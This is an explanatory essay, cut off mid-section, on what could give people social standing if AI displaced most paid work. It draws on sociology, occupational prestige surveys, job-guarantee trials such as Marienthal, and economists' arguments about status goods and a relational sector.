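# Sources of social status in economies where AI has displaced most paid labor

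## What social status is and how paid work came to supply it

Social status, or standing, is a person's rank in how much others respect and defer to them. Other people grant it, and nobody can buy it directly. In modern societies, adults get much of their status from paid jobs, which also provide income and some leverage over employers and governments, who would suffer if the work stopped. If artificial intelligence came to do most of that work more cheaply than people can, all three would be in doubt. A government could replace lost wages with a basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no duty to work, but it could not give people their neighbors' respect. What else might supply that respect, and whether political influence would come with it, depends a good deal on what status is.

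Social status is a matter of esteem, which is respect for a quality or an achievement. People give more esteem to some than to others, whereas everyone is due a basic respect, such as the courtesy a court owes every defendant. A ranking is any shared ordering of people by standing. It can be formal, like army ranks, or informal, like the opinion local plumbers share about which of them do good work.

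### Status, wealth and power

Accounts of social status usually start with the German sociologist Max Weber, who distinguished class, status group and party in *The Distribution of Power* (1921). Members of a class hold the same position in the market because they own similar things or have similar skills to sell, and their chances in life depend on that position. Members of a status group are held in similar honor by their community, and they show it in how they live and whom they marry. A party is an organized attempt to steer collective action by canvassing, obstruction or violence. Weber defined power as the chance of getting one's way even against resistance.

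Money, honor and power overlap, since money pays for the way of life that honor requires. But turning money into honor is slow and unreliable, and the richest person is not necessarily the most honored. Weber observed that privileged groups never fully accept the newly rich, however well the newcomers imitate their manners, and admit only the newcomers' descendants.

In *Why Status Matters for Inequality* (2014), the Stanford sociologist Cecilia Ridgeway argued that people often want money as much for the standing it brings as for what it buys. She recalled an airport shoe-shine man who hoped his daughter would study at Stanford and become a physician, because he wanted her "to be someone."

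Weber also thought that class matters most during technical and economic upheaval, and that honor becomes important again when change slows. If he was right, people would fight mostly about money in the early years of displacement and more about standing later. This is a very broad generalization, though, and change might not slow in an economy run by AI.

Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, distinguished dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it, from prestige, which is deference that people give freely. They argued that prestige arises from the way humans learn. People acquire skills by copying others, and they benefit most from copying the best. This requires staying close to experts, so learners offer flattery and deference in exchange for access. Once many people do this, newcomers can choose whom to copy by seeing who already has admirers, without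 judging anyone's skill. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in Humans*, reviewed the later evidence and kept the distinction, attributing dominance to threats and intimidation and prestige to competence and the ability to benefit others.

If people granted prestige only so they could learn from the skilled, AI would threaten prestige even where it took nobody's job. People have less reason to defer to the village expert when a machine teaches better without having to be flattered.

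### Why groups rank their members

Ridgeway (2018), in *Understanding the Nature of Status Inequality*, objected that evolutionary accounts are incomplete because they explain who defers to whom in a pair, whereas most human groups have three or more members. Even among fish, experiments by Ivan Chase and colleagues showed that individual differences cannot fully account for the hierarchy that forms in a larger group. Much depends on how the other members react, so rules can also influence who ranks where.

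Her own account starts from a tension in all cooperation. People need one another to get most of what they want, but each also wants a good share of the proceeds and a say in the decisions. Whatever rank people want for themselves, they want everyone else to defer to whoever can contribute most, because they benefit when the group succeeds. So members press one another to defer on that basis, and without anyone having to design it, a norm emerges that members receive esteem and influence in proportion to their perceived value to the shared effort.

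Groups seem to enforce status rankings. Ridgeway cites a study of MBA students in which those who claimed more status than their teammates thought they deserved ended up isolated and disliked. In one of her own experiments, group members turned on a person who tried to take over by dominance but lacked the competence to lead. A later experiment tested whether people approve of deference only when they receive it themselves. High-ranking participants judged a low-ranking teammate who either gave way in a disagreement or held out. They preferred the one who gave way, by nearly the same margin whether the disagreement was with them or with somebody else. They seem to have been applying a general rule about deference, not just showing gratitude for being agreed with.

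To apply the norm, people need some idea of what counts as valuable. They get it from what Ridgeway calls status beliefs, which are shared assumptions about which traits and kinds of people are more competent and more worthy. She compares the norm to a grammar and the beliefs to its vocabulary. Some of these beliefs are quite unfair, such as those about race and gender, which raise or lower people's standing regardless of what they contribute. Even people who reject such beliefs have to take into account that others hold them.

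On this account, the signs of a person's value change over time, so a job need not be one of them. But if esteem follows contribution to a shared effort, new signs will not help people whose contribution nobody needs, unless they can find other shared efforts where they are needed. It is uncertain how widely this link between esteem and contribution holds, because much of the direct evidence comes from small teams working on a task, and a nation of strangers may not behave like a team.

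### How a job became the public marker of standing

For much of recorded history, working for a living lowered a person's status. Susskind (2023), in *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, collected some of the ancient evidence. Plato's ideal state gave artisans no part in politics. Aristotle held that citizens should not live as artisans or tradesmen, a life he considered ignoble. Thebes barred from office anyone who had been in trade within the previous ten years. Xenophon's Socrates says that some cities banned their citizens from practicing the mechanical crafts. Weber found the same attitude among privileged groups generally, who avoided physical labor and commerce and looked down even on art made for money.

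These are the opinions of men who did not need wages, and potters may have thought more highly of their own trade. They still show that a society can separate honor from paid work. This one did so under conditions where gentlemen could distinguish themselves in politics and war while other people, many of them slaves, did the work.

The reversal took centuries. Weber explained it in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* by arguing that Protestant teaching turned diligence in an ordinary occupation into a religious duty, though historians still dispute how much that explains. The writers Susskind quotes show the change. Adam Smith treated work as "toil and trouble." Marx condemned the factory but believed that people could realize themselves through work they controlled. By 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall was warning that a man "rapidly degenerates" without hard work to do.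 In the mid-twentieth century the philosopher Hannah Arendt described a "society of laborers" that had forgotten the higher activities that would make freedom from labor worth wanting.

By then there was a firm norm that able adults should have jobs, and those who did not lost respect. Occupation also fits Ridgeway's account well. Strangers in a city who cannot see one another's contributions can ask "What do you do?" and get an answer that both know how to rank.

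Sociologists have measured that ranking since the 1940s. *Measuring Occupational Prestige on the 2012 General Social Survey* (Smith and Son, 2014) describes the American version. Interviewers gave each respondent 90 cards with job titles to sort into a ladder of nine boxes by the job's social standing. In all, 1,001 people rated some or all of their cards, which were drawn from a pool of 860 titles. Physicians averaged 7.6, janitors 3.0, and panhandlers, included for comparison, 2.1. A card labeled "My Own Occupation" averaged 5.4, a little above the middle of the ladder.

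The scores reflect more than pay. Priests (6.3) scored about the same as bankers (6.1), and home-care aides for the elderly (5.1) about the same as insurance agents (4.8). Fewer than a hundred people rated most of the titles, so gaps this small mean little, but pay alone would not predict such similar scores. The scores also do not simply track usefulness. *Occupational Prestige and Occupational Social Value in the United Kingdom* (2024), based on 2,429 respondents, has separate scales for a job's prestige and its value to society, and the two are correlated but distinct.

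Occupational prestige surveys provide limited evidence about a future without jobs. All but nine of the American titles came from the census list of occupations, and the other nine included "Businessman" and "Street Corner Drug Dealer." Full-time parents and retired volunteers were not on the list. The scale ranks people by their jobs but does not measure how much status they lose when they stop working. They also lose the latent benefits of a job, such as daily structure and company.

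### Labor leverage

Work also gives people labor leverage, a kind of power that has little to do with esteem. People have this power over employers and governments because they can harm them by withdrawing their work or the taxes on it.

Workers' leverage over an employer is limited by the price of the next best substitute for their work. Suppose a crew adds $1,000 a day to a firm's income, after all other costs, and the firm has no other way to get the work done. A strike then costs the firm $1,000 a day, and it will give up a fair amount to end one. Now suppose a machine can do the same work for $200 a day. The crew is as skilled and useful as before, but a strike now costs the firm at most $200 a day.

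Governments also depend on people working. They tax wages and payrolls, and they need clerks, police and soldiers to carry out their orders. A population that stops working can therefore hurt a government that has no reason to fear a strike at a single employer. Some theories of democracy hold that this dependence is a large part of why rulers shared power. AI weakens workers' hold over both employers and governments. Tawil (2026) sets out the case for alarm in *The AI Labor Debate*, writing that AI systems "never unionize, and require no healthcare or payroll taxes."

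An occupation's leverage can differ sharply from its social standing. Longshoremen scored 3.8 on the American ladder, two and a half boxes below priests, yet they can close a port. A strike by priests would do less economic damage. A new source of respect would therefore not automatically give people influence.

### The displacement scenario and the economy of late 2026

In this scenario, AI can do most of the tasks now done for pay more cheaply than people can, and total output is high. People need not have lost any ability. If a machine keeps the books for a dollar a day, nobody who only wants the books kept will pay a human bookkeeper much more than that, even if he is as good as ever. Some jobs can remain, since some buyers will want a person whatever the price. The scenario leaves open who owns the machines and how the output reaches everyone else.

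People disagree about whether AI will displace most paid labor. Tawil sorts opinion into three camps. The alarmed expect AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labor within about a decade; the economist Anton Korinek, whom Tawil quotes, thinks it possible that "labor itself becomes optional for the economy." The patient expect the change to take several decades, because AI systems are unreliable and firms are slow to reorganize. The excited expect AI to create more work for people than it removes. The patient camp's case rested partly on what AI could not do in early 2026, and that part goes out of date quickly. Its stronger argument is that firms adopt AI slowly, and employment figures can help test it.

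On those figures, the United States is far from the scenario. In November 2026, 59.3% of adults had a job and the unemployment rate was 4.0%, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which republishes official statistics. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month, though analysts had expected growth of about 90,000. That drop is very small in a labor force of roughly 170 million, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics described employment as "essentially unchanged," according to Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026).

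The low unemployment rate could hide displacement, because it counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, notes that the rate fell in November because people left the labor force, which shrank by a million over the year. Some may have been displaced workers who gave up looking, but others may have retired, and one economist Rainey quotes read the same report as a sign of full employment. The evidence on pay is also mixed. Hourly wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, so real wages fell, but the drop was far smaller than the collapse the scenario implies. Investment in AI was also creating some jobs, including in manufacturing.

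Displacement may have begun in white-collar hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported an analysis by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The analysts attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause. Reduced hiring would affect young people first. Tawil cites a Stanford preprint from November 2025 that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reported in September that the job market for some recent graduates, especially in computer science, had become as hard as in a major recession.

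If AI is the cause, the pattern matters for status as well as income. When a stranger asks what they do, someone who lost a job at fifty can still say what he used to do, but a graduate whom nobody ever hires has no occupation to name.

### Other places standing could come from

Governments could keep people in jobs for the respect that jobs earn, for instance through a job guarantee, which promises paid work to anyone who wants it. Buyers could keep paying for goods and services because a particular person provided them, which would sustain a relational sector. Some would pay for the rank such purchases confer, as Thorstein Veblen's leisure class did. Raising children and looking after the old could earn the honor that now goes to employment. Volunteer services could award rank for unpaid duty. Monasteries and communities of religious scholars already give their members standing without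 wages, and other communities might be modeled on them. Scientists, mathematicians and game players could keep ranking one another by human achievement after machines outperform them all.

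## Keeping people in jobs for the respect that jobs earn

A government worried about lost respect could try to keep people employed after AI can do their work. It could ban AI from some occupations, make firms hire people, or create public jobs. The best argument for this is that a job lets people earn the respect of strangers through what they do. In her 2026 essay *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Clara Collier makes this argument by describing people who had to earn respect in other ways.

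### Respect from strangers

Collier expects that once machines do everything else, people will depend on their relationships for status, and she does not welcome the prospect. She does not claim that people need work to have meaningful lives, since most people in history had no career, but she thinks everyone needs some way to win the respect of their peers. Where respect comes from belonging to a group, whatever one member does reflects on the rest, so members watch one another closely and distrust newcomers. A job offers an alternative, because a waitress can win respect for her skill from customers who know nothing about her family.

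Collier's examples include the court of Louis XIV at Versailles, where the courtiers were rich, did not work for pay, and got ahead through connections. The duc de Saint-Simon, whose memoirs she uses, spent much of his life on disputes such as whether magistrates could wear a certain hat in the presence of dukes. Courtiers went to the theater to see who else was there and to look for signs of factional loyalty in one another's clothes. Catherine the Great was far more open-minded than Saint-Simon, but her memoirs describe much the same life in St. Petersburg.

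Susan Ostrander's *Women of the Upper Class* (1984) describes a gentler version among wealthy women in a Midwestern city. Only one of them had a job. The others sat on the boards of the opera, the symphony, hospitals and charities, where they mostly raised money. About a third disliked the work but did it anyway, and few could point to results. One admitted that "it's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying." Many wanted to limit the influence of the charities' paid managers and of the people the charities served. One woman still called herself an outsider twenty years after marrying into one of the city's oldest families.

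Collier's third group, working-class Italian Americans in the West End of Boston, was poor. The sociologist Herbert Gans lived among them in 1957 and 1958 and described them in *The Urban Villagers* (1962). They spent their evenings with relatives and childhood friends, and they admired a good talker more than a good worker. They also punished anyone who stood out, and boys who did well at school or wanted office jobs could expect bullying. When the city decided to demolish the neighborhood, the residents repeatedly failed to organize against it, partly because they distrusted anyone who tried to lead.

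Collier picked these three cases, and they cannot establish a general rule. Her argument is stronger because dukes, society hostesses and day laborers have so little else in common, but each group had other reasons to be clannish. At Versailles the king controlled most of what courtiers wanted, so they would probably have schemed for his favor whatever they thought of work. Collier cautions, following the sociologist Norbert Elias, that a world without work does not inevitably produce such courts. Ostrander's women had inherited privileges to protect. Gans thought the West Enders distrusted outsiders mostly as a rational response to poverty, bad employers and corrupt politicians, and he saw this distrust fading as conditions improved.

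The West End is also an awkward case because its men had jobs. The jobs were dull and insecure, and they earned the men little respect. So employment does not by itself free people from dependence on the group. Workplaces also don't always judge people by what they can do. Collier cites Studs Terkel's interviews with Chicago workers in the early 1970s. One of the men Terkel met was a Black assembly-line worker who was earning a degree to get white-collar jobs he could already have done.

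Collier's evidence from people who liked working is more direct. The anthropologist Claudia Strauss found that people returning to work after the pandemic lockdowns were glad to feel competent and respected again, though none of them lived for their jobs. Terkel's happiest subjects felt skilled, useful and respected by their peers, while the unhappy ones complained more about condescension and being spied on than about repetitive tasks. This supports the view that people benefit when they can earn respect for skill and contribution. To show that only jobs can provide this opportunity, Collier would also need to find that groups that rank people by achievement without paying them, such as amateur chess players, become exclusive too.

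### Work as preparation for democracy

In *The Working Sovereign* (2024), the German philosopher Axel Honneth argues that respect at work matters for democracy. He says theorists of democracy forget that most citizens spend much of their waking life working. To take part in public debate as equals, people need enough money to be independent, enough free time, and the belief that others value their contribution. They also need practice in cooperating and making decisions with others, and work that does not dull their minds. Someone who takes orders all day in a job that nobody respects gets little of this. Honneth would rather improve jobs than replace them with a basic income, because cash does not draw people into cooperation with their fellow citizens.

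The West Enders fit Honneth's account fairly well, since they had unrewarding jobs and were bad at politics, though Gans's explanation would also predict this. But Honneth demands good work. A job that a government preserved only to keep someone busy, with a boss to obey and nothing to decide, would fail most of his tests. People might also learn some of the same habits in groups outside work. In *Productive Justice in the 'Post-Work Future'*, the philosophers Althorpe and Finneron-Burns discuss the related claim that colleagues develop a sense of the common good that helps keep democracies stable. They reply that people can find community among friends, in religious organizations and with others who share a hobby.

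### When a job is worth subsidizing

Suppose that jobs do bring people respect, company and a reason to get up. It does not follow that a government should pay to keep them. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, set out a model of when it should. In the model, work produces goods and uses up leisure. It also brings what economists call amenities, which are benefits other than pay, such as identity or structure. A person's wellbeing is

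u(c − c₀) + v(1 − ℓ) + x(αℓ),

where c is consumption, c₀ is the minimum needed to survive, ℓ is the share of time spent working, and α is the amount of amenity that work brings this person. The functions u, v and x give the value of consumption, leisure and amenities, and in each case more is better but each addition matters less. If w is what the person's work produces, it is worth starting to work when

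w·u′(c − c₀) + α·x′(0) > v′(1).

The left side is the value of the first bit of work, in both goods and amenities. The right side is the value of the leisure it takes up. As machines make everyone richer, extra goods matter less, so u′ falls. If machines also make human work less valuable, w falls too. Society should then phase out work, starting with people who produce little and do not enjoy their jobs. But someone for whom α is greater than v′(1)/x′(0) should keep working even if the work produces nothing.

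Such a person needs no subsidy, because they would work for nothing. There is a case for subsidies only when people don't take into account all the benefits of their work. Their work may benefit others who don't pay for it, for example by making society more stable, or they may underestimate how much good it does them. Suppose an hour of a woman's work produces goods worth $2 and gives her company and structure worth $7, though she thinks they are worth only $5. It also benefits her neighbors by $4. To work that hour, she gives up leisure worth $10. The total benefit is $13, so she ought to work, but she counts only $7 of it and stays at home. A subsidy of $6 makes up the difference, which is the $4 that goes to her neighbors plus the $2 she overlooked. Korinek and Juelfs's general formula for the best subsidy adds the same two amounts.

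The sum can also be negative, in which case the government should tax work. Korinek and Juelfs give the example of people who work hard to gain status and so lower the status of others. Some of the respect people get from jobs depends on rank. If a promotion raises one person above her colleagues, her gain comes partly at their expense and gives the public no reason to subsidize her job. A subsidy makes more sense for jobs that provide the kind of respect everyone on a team can have at once.

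Some jobs, such as those of priests and judges, might survive without a subsidy because people want a human to do them even if a machine would be cheaper and better. Korinek and Juelfs call these "nostalgic jobs." They point out that these jobs would last only if customers could tell a human from a machine, still preferred the human when the machine did better, and had enough income to pay. If too few jobs met these conditions, wages could still fall below what people need to live on.

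Korinek and Juelfs would support jobs for those who want them during a transition, but in the long run they would look for other sources of the same benefits. People disagree about the benefits of work, so a rule that rewards work imposes some people's values on others. Society might also find cheaper ways to provide company or stability. Losing a job tends to make working-age adults miserable, but retiring makes people happier on average, partly because people generally agree that retirees have earned their rest. Korinek and Juelfs find this encouraging and suggest that humanity as a whole could come to see itself as retired, though people who never had an occupation would have nothing to retire from.

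The model also assumes that the amenities of a job do not depend on whether anyone needs the work. That seems about right for companionship and routine, but doubtful for respect.

### Whether people can take pride in a preserved job

Cordasco and Véliz (2025), in *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, argue that a job that exists only because of a protective policy cannot support self-esteem once the worker knows this. They define self-esteem as pride in one's own attainments or advantages. It differs from social status, but the two are connected because people often take pride in being respected.

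They describe four ways in which people get self-esteem from work, and many people combine them. A janitor may be proud of supporting his family, whatever he thinks of cleaning. A writer may be proud of the status of her profession, like the narrator of Elena Ferrante's novels, who wants her friend Lila to admire her. Sherlock Holmes is proud of using a rare skill. A radiologist may be proud of helping prevent cancer deaths.

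Suppose AI can do all these jobs better, but the government keeps it out of them. The janitor knows that a machine would clean better and that a basic income could feed his children. The writer's profession loses its prestige if machines consistently write better novels, unless readers value human authorship for its own sake. The radiologist is in the most uncomfortable position, because her patients would be better off with the machine. If she cares about them, she may feel obliged to campaign for the technology that would replace her. Holmes keeps most of his pride, since he can still enjoy solving hard problems and getting better at it, but he could do that on a basic income without a protected job.

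Cordasco and Véliz consider the objection that the janitor still cleans and still brings home pay. They answer that he would know he had the job as a favor, and that depending on a favor can be humiliating even when it is well meant. Another objection is that people are good at fooling themselves. The radiologist might decide that the machine is less accurate than it is, or that patients need her empathy. Cordasco and Véliz reply that self-esteem is valuable in itself only if it rests on true beliefs, and that people who choose a comforting illusion are treating self-esteem only as a means to happiness. They add that people in some cultures are less prone to flattering illusions, so these illusions would protect people unequally.

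They also consider stopping AI development altogether. Workers could then stay proud of their work, because nobody would know whether a machine could have done it better. They reject this because rival countries would be unlikely to agree, and because it would sacrifice AI's other benefits, including relief from jobs people hate.

Their argument against preserved jobs depends on how people would feel, which they openly say they are judging by intuition. The women in Ostrander's study offer some evidence, but it is mixed. Many of them doubted that their charity work achieved much, and most enjoyed it anyway. But the one who spoke of an "illusion of being useful" seemed embarrassed to have said it. Farmers in many rich countries depend on subsidies and tariffs and do not seem ashamed of farming, though people still need the food. According to *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), public employees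 in Arab countries, many of them in secure and undemanding posts, report being happier than private employees, but people can be happy in a job without being proud of it.

The argument also applies to fewer jobs than it seems to. A teacher in a public school has her job because of government policy, and nobody thinks less of her for it, because the children need teaching. But her pride would suffer if she knew that the work would get done as well or better without her, and her standing probably would too. If groups give esteem for perceived contributions, as Ridgeway argues, neighbors who know that a machine could replace her have less reason to admire her.

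Althorpe and Finneron-Burns reach a similar conclusion by asking what would be lost if both paid and unpaid work mostly disappeared. Of the benefits that philosophers usually attribute to work, they think people could get income, excellence, community and meaning elsewhere, given something like a basic income. The exception is social contribution, which would disappear with work because they define work as activity that meets other people's needs. In a shorter piece, *Should We Mourn the Loss of Work?*, they illustrate the definition by saying that volunteering at a food bank is work and going for a jog is not. People could still build houses as a game, but anyone who needed a house could get one from robots. On this view, people kept in jobs that robots could do would no longer be making a social contribution.

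Althorpe and Finneron-Burns doubt, however, that this loss would be a reason to stop the change. People value contributing because they depend on one another, and if machines met most needs, that dependence would weaken. Future people might then find other grounds for self-respect. Machines could also take over dangerous and dirty jobs. In the United States, Black workers are 39% more likely than white workers to be injured at work, and Hispanic workers are 27% more likely. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns may be right about what future people ought to value, but people who grew up expecting to have jobs could still feel useless, and their neighbors could still look down on them.

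### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

The best recent evidence on jobs created by policy comes from Gramatneusiedl, an Austrian town that includes Marienthal, where researchers studied mass unemployment in the 1930s. From October 2020 to March 2024, the regional employment service offered a job to every resident who had been unemployed for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner (2025) helped design the program and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*.

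Participants first trained for about eight weeks. Some then took subsidized jobs with ordinary employers, but most of those who found work through the program joined a new social enterprise. They earned the minimum wage for their occupation, around €1,500 a month, which was less than half the local average. They could turn down the job without losing their benefits, but nobody who got an offer after the training did.

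Kasy and Lehner paired similar people among the first 62 participants and randomly chose which member of each pair would start first. The early group began work in December 2020 and the others in April 2021, so a survey in February 2021 let them compare people who had started jobs with similar people still waiting. They also surveyed long-term unemployed people in three other towns that had no job guarantee. To look for effects on the whole labor market, they compared unemployment in Gramatneusiedl with a weighted average of unemployment in similar towns. Long-term unemployment nearly disappeared, and they found no sign that the guaranteed jobs had displaced other workers.

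In the first survey, the early group had an average income of €1,280 a month, compared with €888 for those still waiting. The income advantage over people in the other towns fell from about €390 in 2021 to about €140 a year later. The version of the study accepted by a journal, *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), puts the program's cost at €237 per participant per month and the gain in income at €102. The higher incomes therefore covered less than half the cost, so the case for the program depends heavily on its other effects.

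The table gives those effects, on scales from 0 to 1, for the 42 or 43 people who answered. The p-value is the probability of a gain at least this large if the program had no effect.

| Outcome in February 2021 | Still waiting | Early group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Benefits of work (combined index) | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.001 |
| Social recognition | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
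| Sense of contributing to society | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| Social status | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Wellbeing and recognition clearly improved, but starting a job did not raise social status. People who were still waiting already rated their status higher than unemployed people in the other towns did, at 0.61 against 0.50 after adjusting for differences between the groups. In 2022, when the waiting group had also started work, the figures were 0.61 and 0.47. The promise of a job, or perhaps the training and attention that came with it, seems to have raised people's status before they had done any work. Only about a third of the people Kasy and Lehner approached in the other towns answered the survey, so this comparison is weaker than the randomized one.

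The questions also limit what the results can show about standing, because people were asked about themselves and their neighbors were not asked about them. The recognition score came from asking people whether they were important to their friends and whether their friends valued their company, which is different from having the respect of strangers. For status, people placed themselves on a social ladder and said whether their position had recently changed and whether they expected it to change. Anyone looking forward to a job would naturally score higher on the last question.

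The respect that participants gained may not have depended on the town needing their work. Their status rose before they started. Their friends' regard also improved more clearly than their sense of contributing to society, but with so few participants, that difference could easily be due to chance. The program also gave nobody pointless work as a comparison. Participants looked after children, renovated furniture, helped elderly residents and refurbished the local museum, and they could propose projects that they thought the town lacked. No machine was available to do these things at a fraction of the cost. The trial shows that people can benefit from a job that the market would not have created, but it does not test Cordasco and Véliz's claim about jobs that nobody needs a person to do.

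The same is true of the work programs of the New Deal, the American government's response to the Great Depression. The Civilian Conservation Corps employed young men on environmental projects. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* cites research by Aizer and colleagues, who found that taking part added about a year to the men's lives and 4.6% to their lifetime earnings. The Federal Writers' Project paid unemployed writers to record the life stories of thousands of elderly Americans. Collier reports that researchers analyzed these interviews in 2025 and found that work featured as prominently as family in what people said had given their lives meaning. They often mentioned recognition from bosses and peers. So a program that created jobs for unemployed writers produced something scholars still use. Useful work that needs a person would be harder to find in an economy full of capable machines.

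Guaranteed jobs today can also lead to ordinary ones. Ahammer, Halla and colleagues (2025), in *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers*, studied a program that gave unemployed people aged 50 and over up to two years of fully subsidized work. Two years after the program ended, participation had raised their rate of regular employment by 43 percentage points. Austria has begun to extend similar measures nationwide, according to *Helping long-term unemployed people back into work*, a page from UKRI, Britain's research funding agency. If AI had taken most ordinary jobs, a guaranteed job would seldom lead to one, and participants would lose any respect they got for being on their way back to regular work.

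The people in these programs may also have had more to gain than most. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) compares job guarantees with basic income and notes that cash gives people autonomy and security but does not by itself give them status or a daily structure. It suggests that the long-term unemployed, who often have several other disadvantages, might benefit more from a guaranteed job, while people without such disadvantages might do better with cash. Many people displaced by AI would at first resemble the second group. An accountant who lost her job to AI might want respect as much as anyone in Gramatneusiedl, but benefit less from a minimum-wage job renovating furniture.

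## Paying for human work because it confers rank

A person given a job only as a favor may take little pride in it. Nobody would need the favor if people still wanted to buy human work for its own sake. Some economists and philosophers expect that they will, because people want status. Once machines make everything else cheap, employing people may be one of the few ways left to show it.

### Leisure, luxury and positional goods

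The idea goes back to the American economist Thorstein Veblen, who argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that wealth brings esteem only when other people can see it. The oldest way for a rich man to show his wealth was to do nothing useful, which Veblen called conspicuous leisure. A gentleman cultivated elaborate manners or learned dead languages because these took years to acquire and earned no money. He also kept servants, and the idler and better dressed they were, the more wealth they displayed. Conspicuous consumption became the more effective display in cities full of strangers, where few people knew how a man spent his days but anyone could see his clothes and carriage.

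Veblen thought that growth could never satisfy this desire, since each person wants to have more than the others. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the British economist Fred Hirsch developed the point by writing about positional goods, whose value depends on others having less of them. Growth cannot supply these goods to everyone, just as nobody in a crowd sees better when everyone stands on tiptoe. Hirsch argued that as ordinary goods become cheap, people put more of their money and effort into competing for positional ones, such as houses in the best districts. He therefore expected growth to disappoint people. His argument is more hopeful for someone worried about jobs, because a want that factories cannot satisfy might sustain demand for human work.

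### A machine that makes everything free

Alfano and Maffettone (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *A world without work?*. They complain that the debate about automation focuses almost entirely on production, as if people would stop working once machines could make everything more cheaply. What people would then want to buy also matters.

The argument starts from three properties of status. First, nobody can buy status directly, so people buy visible things in the hope of earning it. Prada sells an €870 sneaker that does nothing more than a much cheaper shoe except display the logo. Second, status is positional, meaning that one person can rise only if another falls. Third, as Hirsch argued, growth intensifies the competition. When everybody can afford good shoes, people have more money left to bid for things whose supply cannot grow, such as Van Gogh's paintings.

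Alfano and Maffettone then imagine a machine that produces any good, and most services, at no cost. In the first phase the machine is still spreading, and the most popular goods become free first. Meanwhile, Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol, spreads to more and more of the things that people still make. A Beethoven quartet takes four musicians as long to play now as it did in Beethoven's day, while a factory worker produces many times more. Factory wages rise with output, and musicians' wages have to rise too or the musicians will leave for better-paid work, so concerts become expensive compared with manufactured goods. Alfano and Maffettone concede that labor might become so expensive at this stage that people buy less of it.

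In the second phase, everyone has the machine, so prices fall to zero and firms have no reason to make anything. The sneakers no longer impress anybody because anyone can have a perfect copy. Human time remains scarce, since each person still has only 24 hours in a day. People who want to display their rank therefore buy goods and services that take up somebody's time, such as a hand-sewn dress. These human-made versions are the only part of the economy where productivity cannot rise, and people have nearly all their resources free to spend on them. Baumol's disease therefore now helps workers, by raising wages above what the work's output alone would justify. Similarly, handmade furniture became a luxury after factories learned to make furniture cheaply.

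If goods are free, buyers have little to offer a worker except other people's time. A tailor who wants singing lessons may not find a singer who wants a suit, so people would still use money, and there would still be wages and a labor market.

The argument depends on people continuing to compete through what they consume. Veblen's gentlemen competed through leisure, and people with a lot of free time might compete at chess or in piety instead. Besides human time, other things would still be scarce, such as Van Goghs and houses by the sea. Alfano and Maffettone admit that their argument would fail if the machine could copy human beings. A robot that passed for a person would weaken it in much the same way, at least among the buyers it fooled.

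### The relational sector

The University of Chicago economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion from economic history. In 1900 about 40% of American workers farmed, and today fewer than 2% do. As food became cheap, people spent more of their income on manufactured goods and later on services, and workers followed that spending. Imas expects AI to do the same to everything that people buy without caring who made it. Spending would then move to what he calls the relational sector, which he defined on the Dwarkesh Podcast as goods and services where having a human involved is part of the value.

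Baumol's disease is secondary in Imas's account, which relies on research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri attributing over 75% of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes. As people get richer, they want different things as well as more of the same. In American survey data from 2022, the richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

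Imas told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason*, that he had in mind nurses, teachers and baristas, and that readers were wrong to think mainly of artists and performers. Starbucks spent years automating its cafés, then decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas, because customers stayed longer when they got ceramic cups and handwritten notes. By Imas's count, relational fields already employ nearly 50 million Americans. That figure probably overstates the demand for human company, since hospitals employ nurses largely because somebody has to do the nursing. Imas answers that AI will take over the routine half of such jobs and leave the attention and emotional support. He claims that workers' share of total income will stay well above zero, but not that it will avoid falling. He also thinks the argument fits rich countries best, and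 that it could fail even there if automation moves faster than people can change jobs.

### What buyers pay for

Imas links rank to envy. Following the French thinker René Girard, he holds that people want things partly because others want them and cannot have them. Imas and Madarász (2023) tested this in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* with 118 people and a custom T-shirt. In some sessions, everyone could offer to buy a shirt. In others, the experimenter first rolled a die to decide who could not. Those still allowed to buy offered a median of $5, compared with $2.50 when no one was excluded, and their average offer was nearly 50% higher.

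In a second experiment they auctioned the shirt, and excluding people at random again raised the bids. But when they excluded the people who had wanted the shirt least, bids were close to those made when nobody was excluded. Buyers seem to have enjoyed owning something that others wanted at least as much as they did. In a later study with 100 people and an art print, exclusion raised the median offer by 50%, so Imas's summary that willingness to pay "roughly doubled" fits only some of the results.

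These experiments show that people will pay for exclusivity, but a machine can also make a one-of-a-kind T-shirt. Imas and Graelin Mandel linked exclusivity to human work in an experiment where people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made art and 21%, nearly half as much, to the value of AI-generated art. Buyers apparently felt that an AI could always make another one.

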